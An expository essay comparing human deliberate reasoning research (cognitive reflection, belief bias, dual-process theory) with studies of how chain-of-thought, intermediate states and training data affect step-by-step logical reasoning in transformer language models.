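# Can Fine-Tuning Teach Language Models Deliberate, Step-by-Step Rigour?

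## Deliberate reasoning in people and the question for language models

Deliberate reasoning is thinking through a problem slowly, in explicit steps, instead of answering at once. People reason this way when they work through a proof, trace a fault in a circuit or decide whether a contract permits something. Done well, it is rigorous, meaning that every step follows from earlier ones by a rule that somebody could state and check. People manage this only some of the time, and psychologists have spent more than half a century measuring how often.

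Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. Some of the arguments they write are sound. Others are pseudo-logic, which is text with the form of an argument whose conclusion came from surface association and whose steps need not be valid. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it further, which they call fine-tuning. The question is whether fine-tuning can teach a model deliberate rigour or only more convincing pseudo-logic. The standard of comparison is human reasoning, which is itself less orderly than it appears.

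### What careful reasoners do

A person reasoning carefully holds a rule in mind, sets aside what they already believe about the answer, applies the rule one step at a time and then checks the result. Consider a puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of ten cents. A careful reasoner sets that answer aside and writes down the conditions. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the pair costs 2x + 1.00. Since the pair costs 1.10, 2x must be 0.10 and x must be 0.05. To check, $1.05 and $0.05 add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00, as required. A one-dollar bat and a ten-cent ball also add up to $1.10, but they differ by only ninety cents.

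Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this puzzle with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American university students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half had a perfect score. People do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. That problem has the same structure, but its numbers are less round and don't suggest an immediate answer, so the algebra is not what makes the original puzzle hard. People who fail the puzzle also have little idea that they have failed. Respondents who answered "ten cents" guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who correctly answered "five cents" guessed 62%.

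Setting beliefs aside matters more in a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, give this example: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid because the premises don't force the conclusion. They establish only that flowers and roses both need water. Validity depends on the argument's form, whatever the words refer to, and replacing "roses" with "cats" keeps the form and leaves the premises true, but gives the false conclusion that cats are flowers.

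Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In the classic experiment (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. Both logic and belief affected their judgments, and belief led to the most errors when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion.

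People do even worse on Peter Wason's selection task, where prior beliefs don't distract them. They see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. When Johnson-Laird and Wason tallied the choices of 128 people in 1970, five had picked the right pair.

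### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory is the standard explanation of such errors. Its proponents hold that people think in two ways, one quick and effortless, the other slow and laborious. Daniel Kahneman made these famous as System 1 and System 2 in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* adapts a table in which Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich gave the theory a stricter form. In their version, Type 1 processing is autonomous, while Type 2 processing requires working memory, the small store in which people keep things in mind while using them. Type 2 processing also makes possible "cognitive decoupling", which a reasoner needs to consider an argument about roses apart from what everyone knows about roses.

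Evans and Stanovich treat speed, consciousness and rule-following as typical correlates and leave them out of the definition, which is wise. Older versions of the theory used long lists of opposites, such as conscious and unconscious or abstract and contextual. *Dual Process Theory* points out that even six such pairs can combine in 64 ways. Nothing guarantees that real thinking is limited to two of those combinations.

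In the most influential version of dual-process theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing sometimes steps in to correct it. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman's conclusion from the bat-and-ball puzzle that many people are "overconfident, prone to place too much faith in their intuitions", and avoid mental effort because they dislike it. Several findings fit this account. Frederick saw the wrong answer, "10 cents", crossed out beside the correct "5 cents" in the margins of test papers, and never the reverse. *Slower is not always better* reports that correct answers to the same puzzle took longer than the intuitive error. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found that people given two seconds to judge syllogisms made more mistakes than people with unlimited time.

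It is doubtful that rigour comes only from deliberation or that the cure for error is to slow down, though both would follow if this account were complete.

In *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), Andrew Meyer and Frederick report 59 studies, with more than 72,000 participants, that tested ways to help people solve the problem. Warning people that many get the problem wrong raised accuracy from 13% to 23%. Telling them that the answer was not ten cents added between 16 and 23 percentage points, but many still failed. Only 31% got it right when asked to consider whether the answer might be five cents, and 77% when told to enter five cents. Meyer and Frederick divide the people who first say "ten cents" into the "careless", who correct themselves once they learn they are wrong, and the "hopeless", who do not. The distinction matters because extra thinking time helps only people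 who have a sound procedure to follow.

The psychologist Wim De Neys has been the most persistent critic of the other half, that correct answers must come from deliberation. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) calls this the exclusivity assumption and argues against it from experiments in which people answer every problem twice, first under pressure and then with as much time as they like. In *Adieu Bias*, participants had three seconds to give the first answer while remembering a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which left little working memory for anything else. People who ended up right had more often than not been right from the start, whereas they should have started out wrong if deliberation produced the correct answers. *The smart intuitor* reports that cognitive ability correlated with correct first answers at 0.44, but with correcting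 a wrong first answer at only 0.22. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which time limits and similar constraints lowered accuracy on classic problems from 62% to 52%, a smaller loss than one would expect if careful thought were indispensable.

The evidence has limits, some of which De Neys concedes. Experimenters cannot prove that three seconds excluded all deliberation, and the theory has no threshold at which intuition ends. Correct answers, whether intuitive or deliberate, are also infrequent on these problems, as *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* points out, so the finding describes a capable minority. Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, reports that when people think aloud, the share of correct answers reached without reflection ranges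 from about 20% to 80% depending on the problem, with the bat and ball at the high end. Few researchers still dispute that fast correct answers occur, but they disagree about how often.

Correct intuitions most likely come from practice. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave people who did not already know the bat-and-ball answer a short explanation of why five cents is right and ten cents wrong. Accuracy rose from 21.2% on the original puzzle to 68.3% on a version with a banana and an apple. After a second explanation, 53.9% solved a further version within seconds. In the full experiments, which used the two-answer method, the improvement appeared in the hurried first answers and was still present two months later. De Neys argues that a rule that once took effort becomes automatic through repetition, as fractions do at school. Chess masters and experienced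 proof-readers presumably develop much of their skill the same way. Trained intuition can therefore be correct, but Boissin's experiments showed this only for puzzles with a single structure, which is much narrower than the ability to reason.

Deliberation does some work that intuition cannot easily take over. De Neys lists suppressing a tempting answer, executing a procedure and searching for a justification. To multiply 220 by 30, for example, a person can compute 22 times 3, but must keep the 66 in memory while counting two zeros to get 6,600. Searching for a justification is less reliable, because people also look for reasons to support wrong hunches. But Beauvais (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, found that people justified correct answers better after deliberating than after answering quickly, in two of three kinds of problem. An intuition may well be right, but the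 person who has it often cannot show why, and rigour requires that they can.

A theory of deliberation also has to explain how people know when to start. If they had to notice that a hunch conflicts with the answer from slow thinking, slow thinking would already have to be running. De Neys proposes that fast thinking produces competing hunches, and that the conflict between them determines whether a person deliberates. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two hunches on a scale from 0 to 1, uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, and a person deliberates when U passes some threshold. Hunches of strength 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.9, so the person probably deliberates. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.3, so the person accepts the stronger hunch without examining it. The formula is only a sketch, but it accounts for the people who confidently said "ten cents", because a wrong hunch that is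 much stronger than its competitors doesn't trigger the deliberation that might correct it.

Some researchers doubt that there are two processes. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, argue that one model of the underlying process can account for both kinds of decision. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught people how neighbouring lights in a chain of five affected each other, then asked them to predict lights further along. A five-second limit reduced accuracy at every distance, as if people still reasoned step by step but made more mistakes at each step. The researchers had expected the limit to eliminate reasoning across several links but spare the links people had learned directly. With lights that are only on or off, two errors cancel, so a chain of n steps with error rate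 p per step gives the right answer with probability ½[1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]. For p = 0.1, that is 90% for one step and about 70% for four. On this view, careful reasoning is ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a lower error rate, and longer arguments need a lower rate to be equally reliable.

### The question reaches language models

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose samples of news stories, fiction and student essays struck many readers as uncannily good. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin noticed that the samples had the right style throughout but seemed good only to readers who skimmed. A report on newly discovered unicorns named the animals after their "distinctive horn" and gave them four horns in the next sentence. In a scientific-sounding passage, researchers reconstructed a brain from a sample taken near the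 chest. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 wrote like a person who is not concentrating, and that readers who are not concentrating cannot tell its writing from a human's.

The essay draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who complained that most students learn little more than which words go together. Hanson called talk produced this way "babbling". Students can get by with it until an exam question has a deep answer that differs from the one word associations suggest, and then most of them get it wrong. The bat-and-ball problem and the syllogism about roses are both questions of this kind.

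Constantin relied on a few samples that OpenAI had picked for their quality and on personal impressions, some of which commenters disputed. Constantin also supposed that explicit reasoning was generally beyond the machine learning of the day. That was a poor guide to later language models, which now solve difficult problems in mathematics and logic. The warning about readers has held up better, since fluent, well-organised text is very weak evidence that anyone, or anything, checked the argument.

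The blogger nostalgebraist later suggested what the missing concentration might consist of, drawing on introspection to describe a game between two parts of the mind. A "babbler" produces inner monologue that sounds right, and a "critic" then checks whether it makes sense, whether it would prove too much and whether there are counterexamples. The critic throws most of it out and the babbler tries again. On this account, models like GPT had the babbler but not the critic. Each word they wrote became a fixed part of the text from which they predicted the next, so they could not take back an argument once it had visibly gone wrong. Introspection is weak evidence about how minds work, and nostalgebraist did not suppose that everyone thinks this way, but the account is useful because it identifies the critic as what one would have to add.

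It also helps explain why a model might not pick up the critic's habits from reading. Writers delete what the critic rejects. A textbook solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle starts with "let x be the price of the ball" and ends with five cents. It leaves out the "10 cents" that Frederick found crossed out in the margins, and the doubt that led someone to cross it out. Checks leave even less trace than mistakes, because a successful check gives the writer nothing to correct. Published proofs, news reports and legal opinions likewise show only the last of many drafts.

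Some of the reasoning behind a written argument may never have been in words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned people's brains during logic problems and found little or no response in language areas when the deductions became harder. Two people with severe aphasia, who had lost much of those areas to strokes or other injuries, still performed normally on non-verbal tests of reasoning. Kean and colleagues make no claim about how children learn to reason, where language may matter more. In adults, though, a written argument seems to be a report of reasoning that happened in another form, and a program that learns from text has access only to such reports.

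### How models learn to write

All these systems are based on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. During training, the program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these token probabilities, and training raises it across an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. If it is given the bat-and-ball puzzle, it will continue as such texts tend to continue, and those texts include people wrongly answering ten cents as well as people explaining why the answer is five.

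In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses, such as the algebra above written out in full, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The model learns what such a solution looks like at each point, but it may not learn how to find solutions.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes those that score well more likely. A simple scorer for the puzzle would check only for "5 cents" at the end, while a more demanding one would check the algebra. A verifier is any program or model that judges whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct.

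A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model fine-tuned to write a long one. The model can use the trace as scratch paper because each new token depends on the text so far. Prystawski and Goodman note that prompting models to think step by step improves their results on mathematics and logic, where people also need to deliberate, and worsens them on some tasks where deliberation makes people worse. Models also show a belief bias much like the human one. A long trace also partly answers nostalgebraist's complaint. The model can't change its early tokens, but it can write "ten cents", test it against both conditions, write that it fails and begin again. A critic at work would produce text like this, but a model could also learn to write the words of self-correction without correcting anything.

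### What a successful imitation would need

The comparison between people and machines concerns behaviour and the process that produces it, not whether a model has conscious experience. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing in people without mentioning consciousness, and the comparison can leave it out too.

To imitate deliberate reasoning successfully, a model would need to produce steps that form a correct derivation of the answer, a property called trace validity. A verifier or a human reader has to judge this separately from the answer, because a right answer can be recalled without being derived. A model may have memorised "five cents" from the many pages that discuss the bat-and-ball puzzle, and a person may have heard the answer before.

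It would also need to be available on demand. People can slow down by choice or when asked, though Meyer and Frederick's results show that some of them gain little from it. A model with the same ability would reason carefully when a user asked or the problem required it, and would not need to write out long working for simple arithmetic.

Finally, the ability would have to extend to unfamiliar tasks, because deliberate reasoning is worth having for problems where no trained intuition exists. Boissin's participants learned to solve one kind of price puzzle, and a model can certainly do the same. But a model fine-tuned on price puzzles would also have to reason carefully through the syllogism about roses and the nonsense-word problems from Kean and colleagues, where prior beliefs have no bearing on premises such as "if the tep is ag".

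## What separates step-by-step inference from pattern matching

Most people would want pen and paper for an equation much longer than the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Language models also need somewhere to write intermediate steps, because of their architecture. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates the representation of every token, using information from the tokens before it. Many of these updates happen in parallel, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed.

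A language model has a fixed number of layers. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has 64. If a calculation needs a longer chain of intermediate results than the layers can supply, the model can't finish it in the single pass it makes before producing the next token. It can get round this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the text, so the next pass can use it from the first layer.

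### Why a transformer needs written steps

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied this limit using arithmetic expressions such as (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) − 6. A written solution does one operation at a time and copies the rest:

(2 + 3) × (7 − 4) − 6 = 5 × (7 − 4) − 6 = 5 × 3 − 6 = 15 − 6 = 9

A network answering immediately could compute both brackets in the same layer, but it would have to multiply them in a later layer and subtract 6 in a layer after that. That makes three rounds, which any large model can do. Longer and more deeply nested expressions need more rounds.

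Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly answer arithmetic expressions beyond some length if its width grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer with five layers and constant width can, however, write out correct solutions to expressions of any given length, one operation at a time. The impossibility proof assumes that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, TC⁰ contains what circuits of fixed depth can compute, while NC¹ lets the depth grow slowly with the input. Answering directly is hard because some operations must happen before others. By contrast, a network can add up a long list of numbers in a few layers because it can do most of the additions in parallel.

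Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes for an input of n tokens. With no written steps, it stays within TC⁰. About log n steps, or ten for a thousand-token input, add very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem where they would help. With about n steps, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, such as a combination lock that tracks how much of the code has been entered. With about n² steps, it can decide whether one place can be reached from another through a network of one-way streets. With any polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently. For a thousand-token input, n² is already a million steps, so the results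 for n² steps and above describe what is possible in principle.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the simplest form of the argument. Without a trace, the number of layers limits how many calculations a transformer can do in sequence, and a trace of T tokens raises that limit to T. If the trace can be as long as necessary, a transformer can simulate any computer program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in the usual proofs, the transformer writes out the simulated machine's current state and memory, and works out each step from what it has written.

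Training experiments fit the theory. Feng and colleagues gave small transformers a million examples of each of four tasks. Three-layer models that learned from written solutions were almost perfect. Models that learned to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers, and did worse as the problems grew. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early experiment in which fine-tuning a model to skip the working on school mathematics problems cut its accuracy from 20.6% to 5.2%. In its own tests, writing steps helped on inherently serial tasks but not on those a network can do in parallel.

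The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights. They don't show that training will find those weights. A model can also write out steps that don't affect its answer, and detecting this takes other experiments.

### Learning the steps instead of whole solutions

A model can see only a tiny fraction of all possible solutions in training. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) explains how it could learn to produce the others.

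If the next token depends only on the last c tokens, the possible contexts can be drawn as a de Bruijn graph, with a dot for each context and an arrow for each permitted move to the next. For example, if c is 2 and the vocabulary consists of A and B, adding B to the context AB gives the context BB. A reasoning trace is a path from a starting dot to an answer. Nadgir and colleagues remove arrows that could lead in a circle, so that every path ends. A model that has learned all the arrows can join them into paths it has never seen.

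There are usually far fewer arrows than paths. Let |E| be the number of arrows, and let P be the average number of random example traces needed to include every arrow on all but a fraction ε of the paths. Nadgir and colleagues prove that P ≤ |E|/ε. For example, suppose a task has 20 stages with three possible situations at each, and any situation can lead to any of the three at the next stage. The task has 3²⁰ paths, about 3.5 billion, but only 19 × 9 = 171 arrows. Covering 95% of the paths therefore takes at most 171/0.05 = 3,420 examples on average.

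To prove this, suppose that a fraction q of all paths use a certain arrow. The chance that t random examples all miss it is (1 − q)ᵗ, so on average the arrow leaves at most a fraction q(1 − q)ᵗ of the paths uncovered. Summing this over t = 0, 1, 2, … gives q × 1/q = 1, however rare the arrow is, so the total for all the arrows is |E|. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be much larger than its average. It implies that the average number of examples needed before the uncovered fraction falls below ε is at most |E|/ε.

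The theorem gives the number of examples a learner needs, and a real network might need many more. In experiments with artificial graphs, though, small transformers needed only about seven examples per arrow. Some reproduced more than 95% of the possible paths after seeing as few as one in a hundred billion of them. Short examples can also be enough, because together they include every arrow, and the trained models could follow paths longer than any they had seen.

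This worked only when the structure was visible in the text. Nadgir and colleagues disguised some traces with a substitution code that changed every few tokens. The underlying graph was the same, but the models needed more examples, in line with the larger number of arrows in the coded version. The models evidently learned the transitions as written, without discovering the simpler graph behind them.

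### Equations with and without states

Real solutions often depend on things said much earlier. A writer can remove that dependence by including a "state", a piece of text that makes the later steps independent of the earlier ones. Nadgir and colleagues give the example of solving −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122:

| Operation | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from both sides | −4(2x + 13) = −132 |
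| Divide both sides by −4 | 2x + 13 = 33 |
| Subtract 13 from both sides | 2x = 20 |
| Divide both sides by 2 | x = 10 |

A trace without states has only the left-hand column, followed by the answer, 10. A model can read these operations off the shape of the original equation without calculating anything, although they are all correct and a teacher might accept them as working. To produce the 10, it still has to turn −122 into −132, 33, 20 and then 10 without having written down the intermediate numbers. If it also writes the right-hand column, it can work out each number from the previous line.

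Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 50,000 equations. One copy wrote a state after every operation, and others did so after every second, third and so on up to every seventh. Another listed the operations without any states, and another gave only the answer. On new equations, the copy that wrote every state got 97.3% right. The copy that listed only operations got 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% of the copy that gave only the answer. The results barely changed when every copy trained on the same number of tokens, so the extra text in the longer solutions doesn't explain the gap.

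Writing out the states also made the answer more consistent with the working. In the copy without states, 16.6% of correct answers followed a list of operations that did not solve the equation. None of the correct answers did in the copy that wrote every state. It also kept its accuracy on longer problems until they passed 12 operations, the most in its training data.

The researchers then randomly replaced some of the operations in a model's working with others, such as dividing both sides by 5. These replacements were valid algebra and did not change the solution, but the model had to recover from an awkward new equation. With a 0.2 probability of replacement at each step, the copy that wrote every state solved 333 of 1,000 equations and the copy that wrote none solved 473. At 0.3, the figures were 190 and 428.

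The copy without states was more resilient because it mostly predicted the answer from the original question, so changes to the working hardly mattered. This resilience doesn't show that it reasoned well. The copy with states relied on its latest line, so an error in one state carried into later ones. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that problem instead.

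Nadgir and colleagues recommend a moderate number of states as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. But a careful person also works from the latest line, and checks for mistakes by substituting the answer into the original equation. The training solutions contained no such checks. Adding them might work better than writing fewer states, since the model would keep its accuracy and gain a way to detect errors.

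A second experiment, on stories, helps to rule out length as the explanation. The models had to answer questions such as where Nicholas would look for a harmonica that Julia had moved after he left the room. Copies that restated each event and then listed where everyone and everything was, and what people believed, got 86.6% right. Copies that restated each event and then described only the local change got 43.8%, although their traces were about three-quarters as long. Copies that picked out a few key sentences got 69.4% with a typical trace of 38 tokens.

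Larger models seem to write in a similar way without special training on states. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, see only the question and the most recent part of its own trace. On grade-school mathematics, it reached 75% of its normal accuracy with only 70 tokens of recent text, although its correct traces were roughly a thousand tokens or longer. With 70 tokens from random places in the trace, it got nothing right. Its reasoning on these problems was evidently quite local, as one would expect of step-by-step work, though local steps can still be wrong.

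### How a shortcut can pass for logic

A model can also do extremely well on logic problems without learning any logic. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a set of puzzles called SimpleLogic. A typical puzzle might state that Alice is happy and tired, that anyone happy and tired is quiet, and that anyone quiet is kind, then ask whether it follows that Alice is kind. The choice of adjectives doesn't affect the logic, and no puzzle needs more than six steps.

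Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an older transformer from Google that reads the whole puzzle and gives a verdict without writing anything out. They first set its weights by hand so that each layer performed one step of deduction. This version solved every puzzle, which showed that BERT had enough layers for the task. They then trained an ordinary copy on hundreds of thousands of examples to see whether it would learn the same procedure.

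They generated the examples in two ways. In one, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the other, they decided which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce every SimpleLogic puzzle, and the laws of logic are the same for both. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

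| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds together produced high scores on both. A slight change to the second method then reduced accuracy on six-step puzzles to 55.2%, little better than chance.

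BERT had learned clues that correlate with the right answer, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with many rules. In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this imbalance from the training set, accuracy on the other kind of six-step puzzle rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

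Removing every clue to a puzzle's answer, such as its number of facts, is impractical. Among puzzles with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". A balanced set can include at most the other 9.2% and an equal number of true ones, or 18.4% of the puzzles, so researchers must generate about 5.5 times as many as they need. When the number of rules and their average length are also fixed, the share of true answers rises to 99.1%, and researchers must generate 55.6 times as many. Nobody can list every such clue in advance, and combinations of clues are even harder to list.

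High accuracy on puzzles from the same source as the training set is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to reason from data is difficult in general, but the model they tested gave only verdicts. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) describes an extended set of SimpleLogic puzzles with the inference steps written out, so that a model can learn which rule to apply next. These steps are a far better training target than verdicts alone, for the reasons Nadgir and colleagues give.

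### Telling a rule from a shortcut

An argument's validity depends only on its form, so a model that applies a rule of logic should give the same answer when only the content changes. Researchers therefore rename the terms, add irrelevant facts, lengthen the argument or make the conclusion harder to believe, and check whether the answers change.

The simplest test is to rename the terms in a problem. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) describes SimpleLogic puzzles in which strings of random characters replace the adjectives. Anyone following the rules could solve these puzzles just as accurately, while a model that relied on familiar words would struggle.

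Irrelevant facts can mislead a model that relies on shortcuts. A rule about a property that never comes up doesn't change the right answer, but it increases the number of rules, which BERT had learned to use as a shortcut. Many popular tests of logic vary the wording, the number of steps and the irrelevant material all at once. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to tell which of them caused a mistake.

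Length is harder to interpret, because even a reasoner who follows the rules will do worse on longer arguments if every step carries some risk of error, as people did in Prystawski and Goodman's experiments with chains of lights. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguished the two kinds of inference by how the distance between items affects difficulty. Most people can tell at once that windmills are larger than toasters, since the two are so far apart in size. But if they learn that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have to link all three statements to compare Leo with Zoe, so the greater distance makes the problem harder.

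Greater distance should thus help a person or model that compares remembered positions and hinder one that links statements. Russin and colleagues found both patterns in 40 people and in 15 of 18 language models. A gradual fall in accuracy as length increases is therefore compatible with following a rule, and with new material it is even a sign of rule-following. BERT's trouble with six-step puzzles was different, because it could solve puzzles of that length from the familiar source.

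A model can also ignore content too thoroughly. By form alone, "the pet is a dog or a poodle" and "the pet is not a dog" lead to "the pet is a poodle", but anyone who knows that poodles are dogs would reject that conclusion. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024) tests models on cases like this, where the meaning of the premises should block a rule. A version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on propositional logic did better than the original on ordinary problems but much worse on these. Fine-tuning on logic can apparently teach a model to apply rules without teaching it to recognise cases where it shouldn't.

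### Belief and logic in language models

Psychologists had already developed a test for people that varies how believable a problem's content is, so this test has been studied most thoroughly. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gave the same problems to people and to several early models, including GPT-3.5. People and models usually completed "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." logically. On syllogisms, both tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about roses. On Wason's card task, people and most of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, such as a legal drinking age, than with arbitrary ones.

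Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM 2 base models on all 64 forms of syllogism, with content chosen so that belief would not matter. On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%. The models made some of the same mistakes as people. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% of human answers gave the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, and the models also gave a wrong answer with high confidence. The order of the terms, which has no logical significance, affected both the models' answers and people's. On the other 37 forms, which have no valid conclusion, the models scored close to zero because they almost never answered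 that nothing follows.

Those models are now old, and they wrote little or nothing before answering. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) compared direct answers with written reasoning in ten newer models. The test problems included valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." They measured the "content effect", which is how much more accurate a model is when belief supports the right verdict, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones. It correctly rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 67.5% of those with believable ones. The two gaps, 39.1 and 30.5 points, average 34.8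 points, a content effect of 0.348.

Written reasoning reduced that to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, it reduced the effect from 0.213 to 0.014, which is almost nothing.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations to find out why they confuse validity with truth. A network represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as truth can correspond to a direction in the space they define. The directions for "this argument is valid" and "this statement is true" had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers shifted a model's internal numbers towards "true", its verdicts about validity changed. When a model answers immediately, its verdict may therefore depend partly on whether it represents the conclusion as true.

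Other retests had mixed results. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most models tested still showed belief bias, although they judged validity better than plausibility, the opposite of the usual human pattern. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of the card task, models did better with social rules than with other rules, but by less than one would expect of people. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a syllogism competition that penalised entries for their content effect, so accuracy alone was not enough to win.

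Russin and colleagues provide the widest recent test. They asked language models to answer questions from lists of comparisons. Some lists agreed with the real world, and others reversed it, for example by giving small US states more people than large ones. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, direct answers were more accurate when the list agreed with reality. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on reversed lists rose when the model could write more reasoning before answering.

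They then disabled parts of one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing its internal record of how the states rank damaged its direct answers about real populations but not its step-by-step reasoning. Disabling the components that read the list damaged the reasoning but had little effect on the direct answers. This is unusually good evidence that direct answering and step-by-step reasoning are different processes, and that a model writing out its steps is doing more than adding words to a direct answer.

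The training data also affected which process a model learned. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items. If a few orderings dominated, the models memorised them and did poorly with new ones. If all the orderings were about equally common, the models learned to work from the list they were given. Over a broad range in between, they learned to do both. Developers who want a model to reason from premises should probably vary the facts in its training data a great deal, so that memorising them doesn't help.

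### Pattern matching in everyday human reasoning

People also make errors that depend on content, so such errors don't by themselves separate machines from people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say where Chicago is now. The answer is still north, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location. People found such problems harder when a nearby object, such as a painting, replaced the city, although the geography is the same. Most people knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but many answered incorrectly when the soup was on the table.

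People averaged 71%. The model whose answers best matched theirs, Google's gemma-4-12b, averaged 61% and did poorly on much the same kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. Inattention doesn't explain the human errors, because when people in a second group got another look at the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them. Studdiford and Lupyan also interfered with the models' neurons and found that the models' resemblance to people depended more on neurons sensitive to specific content than on those sensitive to abstract structure. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

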